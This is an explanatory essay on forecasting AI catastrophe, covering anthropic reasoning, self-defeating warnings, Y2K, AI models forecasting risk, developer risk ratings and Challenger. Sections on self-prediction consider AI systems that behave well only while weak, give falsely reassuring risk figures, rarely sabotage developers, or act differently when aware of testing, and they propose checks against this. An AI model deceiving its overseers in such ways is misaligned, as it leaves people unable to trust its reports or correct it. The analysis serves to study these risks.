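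A defender of the anthropic shadow can reply that there may be many planets like ours. If 12,500 planets each faced the dangerous world's odds, about one would still have people on it after 100 centuries, and those people would have much the same evidence as people in a mild universe. Whether they should be surprised to be there depends on how we reason about our own place among all possible observers, which philosophers still dispute. On one view, finding ourselves on a surviving planet favours the mild universe just as strongly as before, because that universe has 12,500 times as many of them. On another, we should expect some survivors in either universe, so their survival is little evidence for either.

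The Brookhaven analysis relied on the Earth's survival as evidence that cosmic-ray collisions are harmless. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005 that survival alone couldn't show this, because observers in a dangerous universe would also live on a planet that had survived. They used the Earth's age instead, since observers could have found themselves on a planet that formed earlier or later. If something often destroyed planets, most observers would live on planets that formed early in the history of the universe, before many disasters could have happened, but the Earth formed fairly late. According to Ord and colleagues, this correction gave a risk below one in a trillion a year, although it relied on a complex model of planet formation and disputed reasoning about observers.

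For AI, the dispute makes little difference so far, because the period of possible danger has been short. Suppose AI has carried a 1% annual risk of extinction since late 2022. Humanity then had a 96% chance of surviving until October 2026. Someone who counts survival as evidence should reduce the odds of that theory, relative to a theory of no risk, by only 4%, and someone who doesn't should leave them unchanged. The shadow could hide past AI accidents only if most serious ones killed everybody, and on the same assumption the chance of such an accident was only 4%. On either view, the years since 2022 give a forecaster almost no support for a probability as low as one in a million.

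## What happens when people act on a forecast?

A disaster can also fail to happen because people were warned about it. Suppose a forecaster gives a disaster a 20% chance, people take precautions in response, and nothing happens. The forecast then looks like a false alarm, although the precautions may have prevented the disaster. Social scientists call such a forecast self-defeating or self-negating.

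In the Bible, the prophet Jonah announces that Nineveh will be destroyed, its inhabitants repent, and the city survives. *Capital Markets and Oracles* (Levmore, 2026) retells the story and notes that the economist Alex Tabarrok has recently treated self-negating predictions as a problem of public choice, the economics of political decisions. When a politician pays for precautions that work, voters see the expense but not the disaster it prevented.

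### Forecasts that change the outcome

The sociologist Robert Merton is better known for describing the opposite case. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), he imagined a sound bank in 1932 whose depositors hear that it is insolvent, rush to withdraw their money and so ruin it. In a footnote he also named the "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behaviour so much that it fails to come true. He thought both occurred only in human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not alter its orbit.

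A forecast of AI catastrophe could make the catastrophe less likely or more likely, because people decide how to build and use AI. It might prompt safety rules, or it might resemble another of Merton's examples, in which two nations convinced that war is inevitable arm against each other until war breaks out. A government that expects a rival to build dangerous AI may hurry to build its own first.

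In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting was impossible because people react to forecasts. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper that year, replied that a public forecast can still come true. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, explain the argument. Let *p* be the published forecast and *R*(*p*) the probability of the event once people have responded to it. The forecast is correct if *p* = *R*(*p*). If *R* is continuous, with no sudden jumps, at least one such *p* exists.

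Suppose the risk is 20% if nobody does anything, and each percentage point in the published forecast prompts precautions that remove 0.9 points of risk:

*R(p) = 20% − 0.9 × p*

If a forecaster publishes a risk of 20%, people's response lowers it to 2%, a tenth of her forecast, but if she publishes 2%, the risk stays at 18.2%, about nine times her forecast. Only a forecast of about 10.5% matches the resulting risk. But a forecaster who publishes 10.5% in order to be right leaves people facing about five times the risk they would face if she published 20%.

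If *R* jumps, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose a government takes full precautions when the forecast is 10% or more and does nothing otherwise. Any forecast below 10% then leads to a risk of 20%, and any other forecast leads to 2%. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, similarly found that in a model of a whole economy, a correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses a very narrow class of data.

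In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that a forecaster who may choose among forecasts at random can be calibrated even then. In this example, she could publish 9.9% about 44% of the time and 10% otherwise. Disasters would happen about 10% of the time, as predicted, but her forecasts would be nearly the same whether the risk was 20% or 2%. Perdomo shows that calibrated forecasts of this kind can explain none of the variation in outcomes. His method also requires data on many repeated outcomes, which nobody will have for AI catastrophe.

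Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term "performative prediction" in 2020 for machine-learning models whose predictions change the data they are meant to predict. They call a prediction stable if, given the outcomes it produces, no other prediction would have scored better. An optimal prediction is the one that scores best when each candidate is judged on the outcomes it would itself produce. In the example above, 10.5% is stable, with an expected Brier score of 0.094. A forecast of 20% is ten times too high but scores better, at 0.052, because the precautions make the disaster rare and the outcome easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call improving a score by changing the outcome "steering", as opposed to "learning".

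Forecasters who learn from past outcomes can also mislead themselves. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a cycle in which a model's predictions change the world, which then supplies the data for the next model. Suppose many similar hazards arise every year, and forecasters always publish last year's frequency. If they start by publishing 20%, disasters occur in 2% of cases, so they publish 2% the next year. People relax, the frequency rises to 18.2%, and publishing that figure brings it down to 3.6%. The swings slowly shrink as the frequency approaches 10.5%, but if people reacted more strongly to each forecast, alarm and complacency could alternate indefinitely.

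### A thousand small hazards and ten large ones

Precautions also affect which forecasts people remember after disasters. Suppose perfectly calibrated forecasters assign a 1% risk to each of 1,000 hazards and a 20% risk to each of 10 others, and people take precautions only against those 10, cutting the risk of each to 2%.

| Forecast | Number of hazards | Expected disasters without precautions | Expected disasters with precautions |
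|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| 20% | 10 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Total | 1,010 | 12 | 10.2 |

With precautions, 10 of the 10.2 expected disasters, or 98%, come from hazards that forecasters rated at 1%. Nobody made a mistake, but an investigator who looked up the forecast for each disaster would find that experts had nearly always called it unlikely. There is also an 82% chance that none of the ten hazards rated at 20% leads to a disaster, in which case all ten warnings would look like false alarms.

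Most of this effect comes from the large number of hazards with a 1% forecast. Even without precautions, they would have caused 10 of the 12 disasters. If each group had ten hazards, the 1% group would account for only a third of the disasters expected after precautions.

The example doesn't show that every low forecast was sound. If each of the 1,000 hazards had carried a 3% risk, about 30 would have led to disaster, and almost all of those would again have had a forecast of 1%. To tell the two situations apart, the investigator has to count the hazards that didn't lead to disaster as well as those that did.

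### The year 2000 problem

People still dispute whether the warning about the Year 2000 problem, the best-known technological warning of the 1990s, was self-defeating because people acted on it or simply wrong. Programmers in the 1950s and 1960s had stored years as two digits because computer memory was expensive. Many systems would therefore read 2000 as "00" and either make errors or stop. *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, a February 1999 report by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, described a "worldwide collective crisis". It reported that engineers had already found faults that needed fixing in medical devices, water and electricity control systems, and runway lighting.

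According to the committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the United States spent about $100 billion on the problem, including $8.5 billion in federal money. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which the United Nations and the World Bank set up to coordinate the work, put private spending worldwide at $200 billion. Slate's *Was Y2K a Waste* gives worldwide estimates of $300 billion to $500 billion.

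Very little then went wrong. Some credit card companies billed customers twice, Medicare payments arrived late, a spy satellite system worked less well, and Hong Kong's futures exchange had an outage. The public record probably leaves out many failures. The Senate committee noted that 32 countries officially reported no incidents, even though reliable news services had reported many there. Its chairman, Robert Bennett, said many people abroad were too embarrassed to talk about their problems, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*.

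The main evidence for the repairs is the faults engineers found before the date. Payroll, banking and benefits software used dates constantly, and the Cooperation Center argued that many of these systems would have stopped or produced errors that spread to others. Its director said the work had "averted that crisis", but the Center conceded that nobody will ever know the full extent of the threat.

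Critics pointed out that countries that spent little seemed to fare about as well as those that spent a lot. The Center's index of spending, adjusted for the number of automated systems in each country, ranged from $2 in Bulgaria to $318 in Sweden. The Center replied that countries that depended more on computers had spent proportionately more, and that late starters had paid less for the same work. In 1996, repairs to business software cost an estimated $1 to $2 per line of code. Automated tools later cut that to a few cents, and late starters could also learn from others which machines were safe to leave alone.

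The fall in repair costs could account for much of the gap between Bulgaria and Sweden. Greater dependence on computers explains less, because the index already allows for the number of systems. The Senate committee found the lack of disruption abroad "somewhat surprising". It suggested that countries had done more repairs in the last two months of 1999 than anyone realised, and that many organisations had switched to manual operation or kept extra staff on duty.

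The strongest evidence that a Y2K forecast was mistaken comes from embedded chips, the small processors inside industrial equipment. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2–3% of them would fail. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 suggested a failure rate of 0.001%, at least two thousand times lower. The tests probably covered chips that nobody had repaired, and if so, precautions can't explain the difference.

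The warnings therefore seem to have been largely right about business software and badly wrong about chips. That would justify a large repair programme, though perhaps not spending $100 billion in the United States alone. The Senate committee considered the whole effort justified by the evidence available in 1998 and early 1999. That is the right standard, but the evidence included the mistaken figure for chips. The committee and the Center were also judging work they had promoted, and Slate found that no other agency had since examined whether the money was well spent.

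Starting in September 1999, the Center published three reports that predicted few or no serious disruptions. These reports don't contradict the earlier warnings, because by then engineers had repaired most of the important systems.

### Forecasts that state a policy

Forecasters can avoid this problem by giving a separate forecast for each policy. A forecast of "20% if nobody acts, 2% with full precautions" can remain correct however people respond. Publishing the two figures may change which policy a government chooses, but it has much less effect on the risk under each policy.

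A single figure for AI catastrophe combines the risk under each policy with a guess about which policy governments will adopt. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is 0.5% with strict regulation and 8% without it, and gives regulation an 80% chance:

*0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 8% = 2%*

A forecaster might put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% because she expects regulation, and at 8% without it. An opponent of regulation might then quote her 2% as evidence that the danger is too small to need any. Another forecaster might say 2% with or without regulation because he thinks it would make no difference. Readers can tell these two views apart only if the forecasters give conditional forecasts, one assuming regulation and one assuming none.

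A commenter on an article by Hanania made the same argument, suggesting that some optimistic forecasts surely allow for governments banning or severely restricting the technology. At least a few do, such as those of the Forecasting Research Institute's panellists who expected early incidents to lead to protective rules. The panel's published median doesn't show how many others reasoned this way, or how much higher their figures would have been if they hadn't expected such rules.

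The conditions in the best-known surveys concern technology, such as how fast AI progresses, so the answers don't show how a slowdown or a licensing law would change the risk. By contrast, Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave a 70% chance of extinction assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Quoting his 70% as a forecast of what will actually happen would be the opposite error to quoting the 2% as an argument against regulation.

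The distinction has practical consequences. AI as Normal Technology observed in October 2026 that talk of p(doom) was influencing public debate and policy more than ever before.

Conditional forecasts can also mislead if governments regulate mainly when AI already looks dangerous. Suppose there is an even chance that AI will look alarming. If it does, the risk is 20% without regulation and 10% with it, and governments regulate nine times in ten. If it looks reassuring, the risk is 2% without regulation and 1% with it, and they regulate one time in ten. Regulation halves the risk in both cases. Yet the correct forecast is 9.1% if governments regulate and only 3.8% if they don't, because they mostly regulate when AI looks alarming. It is better to ask how much the same rule would change the risk, given the same evidence about AI.

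### When a failed warning is not a success

When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, anyone who warned of it can claim that the warning prevented it. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, explains that to establish that a belief brought about an outcome, someone must show that a different belief would have led to a different outcome. He applies this test to prophecies that come true, but it applies equally well to those that don't. A person who says that a warning prevented a disaster must give reasons to think that the disaster would have been likely without the warning.

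Those reasons can't come from the fact that no catastrophe occurred. Suppose a reviewer thinks two views of a warning are equally likely: either the chance of catastrophe was 20% without precautions and 2% with them, or there was no danger at all. If people took the precautions and nothing happened, the probability that the danger was real falls only from 50% to 49.5%, which is too small a change to support either the person who gave the warning or her critics.

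Warnings that people ignored provide a better test, because the forecaster can't explain the absence of a disaster by saying that people listened to her. After one ignored warning with no disaster, the probability of the first view falls to 44%. After ten such warnings from the same forecaster about independent hazards, it falls to about 10%.

Where people did act, the reviewer can examine what they changed and whether that could have changed the outcome. Biggs recommends looking for natural experiments, situations that happen to separate the effect of a belief from the effect of the facts. For the year 2000 problem, the systems that nobody repaired come close to a natural experiment. Engineers could also set the clock forward on an unrepaired copy of a system and see whether it failed.

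The same checks would apply to AI. Suppose a warning leads a company to delay a model for six months, and no catastrophe follows its release. If the company used the delay to find and remove a dangerous capability, the warning may have helped. Researchers could test the original version in isolation to see what it would have done. If the company released the same model with the same safeguards under similar conditions, the delay can't explain why no catastrophe happened.

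## Can AI systems and their makers forecast the risk they pose?

AI companies have test results that outside forecasters never see, and AI systems may contain information about their own behaviour that nobody has yet extracted. Either might produce a better forecast of catastrophe than the panels and surveys can, but both may also have reasons to understate the risk.

### Four AI models on one dashboard

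In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a public dashboard on which AI models forecast disasters. Its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) explains that each week every model searches the web, chooses what to read, and submits its probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources. The headline figure is the median of the models' answers.

The Institute uses the four eligible models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, and takes only one from each model family. At the launch, these were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Both companies have a stake in the answer.

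The main questions concern an event that kills at least a tenth of the world's population. The Forecasting Research Institute published the models' forecasts of 10 September beside those its human experts had given in May and June:

| Deadline | AI catastrophe, AI models | AI catastrophe, human experts | Any catastrophe, AI models | Any catastrophe, human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | – | 0.04% | – |
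| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 1.1% | – |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 19% | 10% |

(Harford, writing about two weeks later, gave less than 5% for an AI catastrophe by 2050. He may have used a later update.)

The two groups differ most about the years 2031 to 2050. The human medians imply a fairly steady risk of between 0.06% and 0.09% a year. The AI models' medians imply a risk of 0.01% in the first year, about 0.14% a year from then until the end of 2030, almost 0.3% a year from 2031 to 2050, and 0.14% a year after that.

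The four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). Their median was 6%, so the other two forecasts must have been between 4.5% and 7.5%. Only Opus 5's forecast was close to the human experts'.

The models also forecast human disempowerment by AI and the total harm from cyberattacks, human-caused epidemics and misaligned AI. The thresholds for total harm combine deaths with illness and economic damage, and 100,000 deaths count the same as $220 billion. That threshold could therefore be reached with fewer than 100,000 deaths.

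Each model also forecasts the highest score on the capabilities index six months ahead, and then the risk if progress is faster or slower than it forecast. When the models assumed a score at the 75th percentile of their own forecasts, their probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 1.42 times as high, which would raise 0.47% to about 0.67%.

### How accurate are AI forecasters?

On ordinary questions, AI forecasters caught up with the best humans during 2026. In February, Metaculus (2026) reported that professional forecasters still beat AI models, and projected that the models might overtake the platform's wider community by April and the professionals by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute found that an AI model had matched superforecasters on the institute's own test, ForecastBench. On 5 September, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds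 of entrants, and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) explains that parity here means the difference was too small to be statistically significant. That is weaker than showing that the two are equally good. The essay, whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares the contest results to exhibition matches. Profits from betting are even harder to interpret. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, but this was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and the best results among many traders always owe something to luck.

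The AI systems owe much of their success to the amount they can read. Preseen's system interpreted election results in Amharic for a question about Ethiopia, and followed Vatican newsletters for one about the Pope's travels. Telling the Future estimates that an AI model can do research in half an hour that would take the author a week. Reading more is a large advantage when the answer depends on documents most people haven't found, but a smaller one for AI catastrophe by 2050, where forecasters have mostly read the same arguments and disagree about how to weigh them.

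The most accurate systems are mostly specialised ones built by start-ups. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that general-purpose models, the kind AIRO uses, are about six months behind them.

### Why the accuracy might not carry over

There has been no AI catastrophe to test forecasts against, so the closest available evidence is forecasts of AI progress, and their record is discouraging. According to Astral Codex Ten, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical questions, before the end of the year. The essay lists this forecast among their failures.

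Experts disagree about what these failures mean. Some think that AI capabilities are so closely correlated that several years of misses amount to one piece of bad luck. Others suspect that the forecasting method is at fault. Good forecasters usually start from a historical base rate and adjust it slightly, but in AI, people who reasoned from the single idea that more computing power reliably produces more capable systems have done better. If the second group is right, a forecast for 2030 that relies on base rates probably underestimates capabilities. That error would only partly affect its estimate of the risk, as with the superforecasters of 2022.

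Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that instructing an AI model to assume fast progress doesn't work, because the model raises all its estimates about AI without thinking through what fast progress would imply. About a year earlier, the Institute had also found that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The models have improved since then, but the result is a reason to be cautious about the factor of 1.42.

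The Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game, to test causal forecasts. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play on from there many times to see what the change caused. Nothing comparable exists for long-range forecasts. The ideal experiment would be to remove all knowledge of modern events from a model and ask it to forecast those events.

AI models may also be repeating what people have written. Kauk asked 241 models, without web access, the extinction question from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers'. The models' median also falls between the researchers' median and mean, roughly as we would expect if the models averaged what they had read.

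Two of Kauk's results are harder to explain as averaging. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. And when models reasoned for longer, their best guess hardly changed but the upper end of their range rose. These results could mean that better models understand the danger better. But the models could equally have learned from different texts, or their developers could have trained them differently.

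If the models share their errors, adding more of them doesn't help much. Suppose that the errors of any two models have a correlation of *ρ*. The average of *n* models is then as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

*n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)*

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.8, four models are equivalent to 1.18 independent forecasters, and 241 models to 1.25. Nobody has measured this correlation for questions about catastrophe, because that would require knowing the right answers.

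AI forecasters may also score well because the answers leak. Developers improve their systems by rerunning them on past questions with a snapshot of old data. If the model's training included later news, or a page in the snapshot was edited afterwards, the model may have access to the answer. The choice of questions can also leak the answer. Suppose someone in 2026 builds a test from old questions of the form "Will this happen by 2040?" and keeps only those that have already resolved. These questions can resolve early only if the event has happened, so a model that always answers yes will get full marks.

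Leaks can't explain the results on live questions, such as those in the Metaculus Cup, because nobody knew the answers when the systems made their forecasts. But live contests have to use questions that resolve within months, so no test of AI forecasters has yet been both free of leaks and long-term.

### Can smaller losses test the method?

Harford points out that if we forecast losses of several sizes, we can observe the smaller ones and might learn something from them about the larger ones. If AI models give a 20% chance to each of fifty moderate losses and thirty of them happen, everyone can see within a few years that the forecasts were too low.

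Observed losses might also help to estimate the risk of the catastrophe itself, as small asteroid impacts help to estimate the risk of large ones. At AIRO's exchange rate of $2.2 million per death, the death of 800 million people counts as a loss of about $1,800 trillion. If AI causes ten losses of at least $1 billion a year, and losses ten times as large are always a third as common, the risk of the catastrophe is about 1% a year. If they are instead always a tenth as common, the risk is about 0.0006% a year.

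Three years of such data would probably distinguish these two patterns, because out of thirty losses above $1 billion, about ten would exceed $10 billion in the first case and only three in the second. But forecasters would still have to extrapolate from these losses to a catastrophe more than 100,000 times as large. For asteroids, physics gives a reason to expect the pattern to continue. For AI, most of the moderate losses may come from fraud and computer break-ins, while the catastrophe people fear involves a system that resists being switched off. In that case, the moderate losses would be good evidence about the risk of fraud but not about the risk of that catastrophe.

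So the reply tests the forecasters and the dangers that range from small to large. It can show that AI models are bad at forecasting harm from AI, but not that their 0.47% figure is right.

AIRO's weekly updates allow another check, because a forecaster whose probability moves more than her uncertainty falls is overreacting. But when Kauk repeated each query five times, chance differences between runs of the same model accounted for almost half of the variation in single answers. Unless each weekly figure averages several runs, a jump from one week to the next may therefore be due to chance alone.

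### Can a model predict its own behaviour?

AIRO's models mostly forecast the behaviour of others. GPT-6 Astra's figure of 7.5% for 2050, for example, is a forecast about governments, companies and future AI systems. A model might be better able to answer a narrower question about its own behaviour, such as whether it would deceive its developers if it had the chance.

Language models have some knowledge of themselves. Kauk cites experiments in which they partly predicted which questions they would answer correctly, described tendencies they had acquired in training, and sometimes detected when researchers had altered their internal states.

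*Looking Inward*, by Binder and colleagues, reports the most relevant of these experiments. They trained one model to answer questions about what it would do in hypothetical situations, for example whether its reply would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They trained a second model on records of how the first had behaved, then had both predict the first model's behaviour in new cases. If the first model does better, it must have some information about itself that the records don't contain. It did better on simple tasks, but the researchers could not get the same result on more complex ones.

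Predicting catastrophe is difficult because it concerns rare acts in situations the model has never encountered. A model's general accuracy is weak evidence that it can predict such acts. A model that would sabotage its developers once in a million conversations can answer "I would not do that" every time and be right 999,999 times in a million.

Forecasting one's own act before deciding on it also poses a logical difficulty. The philosopher Isaac Levi argued that someone still choosing between two options can't assign probabilities to them, because any figure she arrives at becomes irrelevant once she decides. Yet people often forecast their own choices. A smoker who has failed to quit five times can reasonably expect to fail again, even while resolving to succeed. But she bases that forecast on her record, as an outsider would, and an AI system facing a new kind of choice has no such record.

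No method of self-prediction can work for every system. Suppose, for example, that a system forecasts whether it will press a button, then presses it only if the forecast probability was 50% or lower. Its forecast never favours what it actually does. An outsider who keeps her forecast from the system doesn't have this problem. Developers probably wouldn't build such a system, but any system that considers its own forecast when deciding what to do can have a milder version of the problem.

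Developers can get round it by running many copies of a system and counting what they do, which also helps them estimate rare behaviour. This works only if the copies behave as they would in real use. According to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), that year's International AI Safety Report warns that testing before release is getting harder because models are increasingly aware of being studied.

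### What a reassuring answer is worth

An AI system that behaves well only while it is weak would give a low number if asked how likely it is to cause harm, and so would a safe system. Suppose dangerous systems give a low number 95% of the time and safe ones 90% of the time. If the initial probability that a system is dangerous is 5%, a low number raises it to 5.3%. A high number lowers it to 2.6%, because under these assumptions safe systems give high numbers twice as often as dangerous ones.

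An AI system's answer can be worthless even if the system doesn't intend to deceive anyone. A developer that wanted a reassuring product could train the model to give low figures, and the model would repeat them like anything else it had learned. Nor does the 10% that models gave Kauk prove that they were candid. The question was about AI in general, and a system that wanted people to trust it would have reason to repeat a figure that many experts accept.

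The design of *Looking Inward* suggests a partial check. Researchers could compare a model's predictions about itself with those of a second model that has studied its behaviour. If the first model predicted itself better than the second did on harmless subjects but worse on harmful ones, that would be a sign of concealment or a blind spot. The check only works if the harmful behaviour happens often enough for researchers to count it.

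### How developers rate their own models

The International AI Safety Report concluded that the capabilities and behaviour of AI models are often hard to predict "even for developers", and that benchmark results alone can't reliably predict the risk in real use (Computer Weekly, *Second ever international AI safety report published*, 2026). Developers have this difficulty even though they know how they trained their models and can test them more thoroughly than anyone else.

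Companies tend to state their conclusions in words rather than numbers. In October 2025, Anthropic reported a very low but not completely negligible risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Its two main reasons were that the model probably had no consistent dangerous goals and probably could not carry out complex sabotage without being caught. METR reviewed the report and agreed with the conclusion, though not with all of the reasoning.

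An outside review of this kind is much stronger evidence than the company's own statement, but the vague wording limits what a reviewer can agree to. "Very low" could mean one in a thousand or one in a million, much as "small" could at L'Aquila. If a company changed its rating from "very low" to "low" for its next model, readers would learn that the risk had gone up but not whether it had doubled or grown a hundredfold. Nobody could later score such ratings for accuracy.

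The tone also depends on the document. Anthropic's prospectus for selling shares to the public warns that AI could pose an "existential threat to humanity", according to Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). Investors can sue over a risk that a prospectus left out, so the company has good reason to mention the worst case, and it doesn't have to say how probable that is. When a company writes a report to support a model's release, it is tempted to play down the risk instead. The prospectus and the report can still both be true, because the warning concerns AI in general and the report concerns a single model. Evan Hubinger likewise distinguished between the risk from present models and the risk over the next decade.

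A company's risk rating covers only its own models. If ten companies each correctly put their own risk at 0.1% a year, and the risks are independent, the total is about 1% a year. The companies that publish careful assessments may not pose the greatest risk. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who helped write a Harvard study of how AI might enable a major terrorist attack, told the Harvard Gazette that developers can make a model very secure against misuse if they control all access to it and apply every available safeguard. He expects the danger to come mainly from poorly protected models and from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

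### Challenger

The best-known case of an organisation misjudging the risk of its own technology is NASA's space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) compares this case with AI. NASA's managers told the commission investigating the accident that they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. NASA's engineers told the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, that the risk was about 1 in 100 launches.

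NASA's managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight, which meant NASA could launch one every day for 274 years and expect to lose only one. The flight record could not support that estimate. Shuttles had flown 24 times without a loss, but there was a 79% chance of that even if the engineers' higher estimate was right. NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss to be 95% confident of the managers' estimate from flights alone.

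Other rockets provided better evidence. In his appendix to the commission's report, Feynman cited a count of nearly 2,900 rocket flights, of which 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. He thought special care might bring the rate slightly below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. By the end of the programme, NASA had flown 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles, or about 1 in 68.

The difference in method explains much of this thousandfold gap. The engineers estimated how often the shuttle would fail, whereas Price describes the managers' figure as an aim. An aim becomes dangerous when people start to quote it as a measurement. AI companies could make the same mistake by treating their intention to meet a safety threshold as evidence that they have met it.

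Feynman himself suggested two other explanations. The managers may have exaggerated the shuttle's safety to keep government money coming, or they may have believed their figure, in which case they had hardly communicated with their own engineers.

The night before the Challenger launch provides some evidence about incentives. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the booster rockets, knew that cold could stop the boosters' rubber seals from working. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, had warned of a catastrophe in a memo six months earlier. With freezing weather forecast, he and four colleagues argued against launching, and Thiokol's managers at first agreed and recommended a delay. NASA officials objected angrily, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. The managers then overruled their engineers.

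Pressure from their customer can explain why those managers changed their minds, but distance can't, because they had just spent hours listening to the engineers' evidence and had accepted it. The pressure explains only that decision, though, not the figure of 1 in 100,000, which people outside Thiokol had been using. The engineers' own estimate of 1 in 100 also had limits, because it was an average over all launches. The engineers who knew the seals thought a launch in freezing weather was too dangerous.

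AI companies face similar pressures, since a cautious rating can delay a product while competitors release theirs. But the comparison is imperfect, which makes the gap harder to interpret. Price notes that Boisjoly and his colleagues had designed the part whose failure they predicted, so there was little doubt about who the experts were. Nobody can yet identify the part of an AI system that would cause a catastrophe. Some AI safety researchers also chose their work because they were already worried about AI, whereas companies don't hire rocket engineers for expecting rockets to fail.

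Senior management doesn't fit the pattern either. NASA's managers gave the low figure, but Anthropic's chief executive has given high ones for AI. Harford suggests that predictions of doom bring AI companies attention. If so, a company could have an incentive to raise its risk figure for AI in general and lower its risk rating for the model it is about to sell.

To find out which explanation applies to a particular company, someone would have to vary one factor at a time. If outside reviewers who see the same evidence and use the same method reach a much higher figure, incentives are a likely cause. If the company's own engineers privately give higher figures than its executives do, the cause may be distance. If everyone agrees but the method has failed on smaller risks, the method is at fault. Feynman got the engineers' figure by asking them. Before each release, a company or regulator could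 likewise ask the people who built and tested the model for anonymous numerical estimates of how likely the same event is by the same date.

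## How does knowing the outcome distort the judgement of earlier forecasts?

People who know how something turned out tend to overrate how predictable it was, and often remember having expected it. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. If a company collected anonymous estimates from its engineers before a release, those estimates would also be useful after an accident, when nobody could rely on the engineers' memories of what they had expected. Outcome bias is the separate error of judging a decision or forecast by its result, even when the judge knows exactly what information was available to the person who made it. Either error can mislead someone who looks back at forecasts of AI catastrophe, whether or not a catastrophe has happened.

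### A war in Nepal

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the 1975 paper that founded this research, describes an experiment in which students in Israel read a 150-word account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The war began in 1814, and few of the students would have known how it ended. One group read only the account and gave a probability to each of four possible outcomes. Four other groups did the same after reading an extra sentence stating that one of the outcomes had occurred. The stated outcome was different for each group, so three of the four groups received false information.

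| Outcome | Average probability, students who knew no outcome | Average probability, students who read that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, using this war, a near-riot in Atlanta and two cases from psychotherapy. In all 24 comparisons, students gave an outcome a higher probability if they believed it had happened. The average difference was 10.8 percentage points, which roughly doubled the odds. The proportional effect was larger for outcomes that had seemed unlikely.

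The students also weighed the facts differently. The account mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale of relevance, students who believed the British had won gave this fact an average of 5.8. Those who believed the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.1, and those who knew no outcome gave it 4.3.

In a second experiment, 80 students read an outcome and tried to answer as they would have without knowing it, but they still overrated it by 9.2 points on average. A third experiment came closest to reviewing another person's forecast. Students had to guess what others who didn't know the outcome had answered, and those who had read an outcome overrated it by 8.7 points. Neither figure was significantly smaller than the original 10.8.

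If hindsight doubled a reviewer's estimate of the odds of an AI catastrophe, she would think the evidence had supported a forecast of 2% when it had supported 1%. That would hardly change her verdict on the forecaster. But the students had no stake in the Gurkha war, and the lowest average probability they gave any outcome in any version was about 6%, so the size of the effect is unknown for a rare disaster that the reviewer has lived through.

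### Nixon's journeys

People also misremember their own forecasts. For *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) asked Israeli students to forecast the results of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. The students estimated the probability of 15 possible events for each trip, such as a meeting with Mao. Two weeks to several months later, the researchers asked them without warning to recall their figures.

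For events they believed had happened, about three quarters of the students tended to remember figures that were too high (67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months). For events they believed had not happened, only 57% tended to remember figures that were too low, a result that could be due to chance.

Fischhoff and Beyth fitted a line to the students' typical answers. It implies that someone who gave an event a 5% chance, and later believed it had happened, would remember giving it about 56%. That figure is rough, because some points on the graph rested on five answers or fewer. The corresponding line for events that didn't happen implies that a forecast of 20% would be remembered correctly. Memory may therefore be a much worse guide to a low forecast after a disaster than to a moderately high one after a quiet period.

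The students believed that 10% of the events they had originally called impossible had happened, as had 16% of those they had given a 5% chance. But of the events they remembered giving less than a 30% chance, they believed hardly any had happened.

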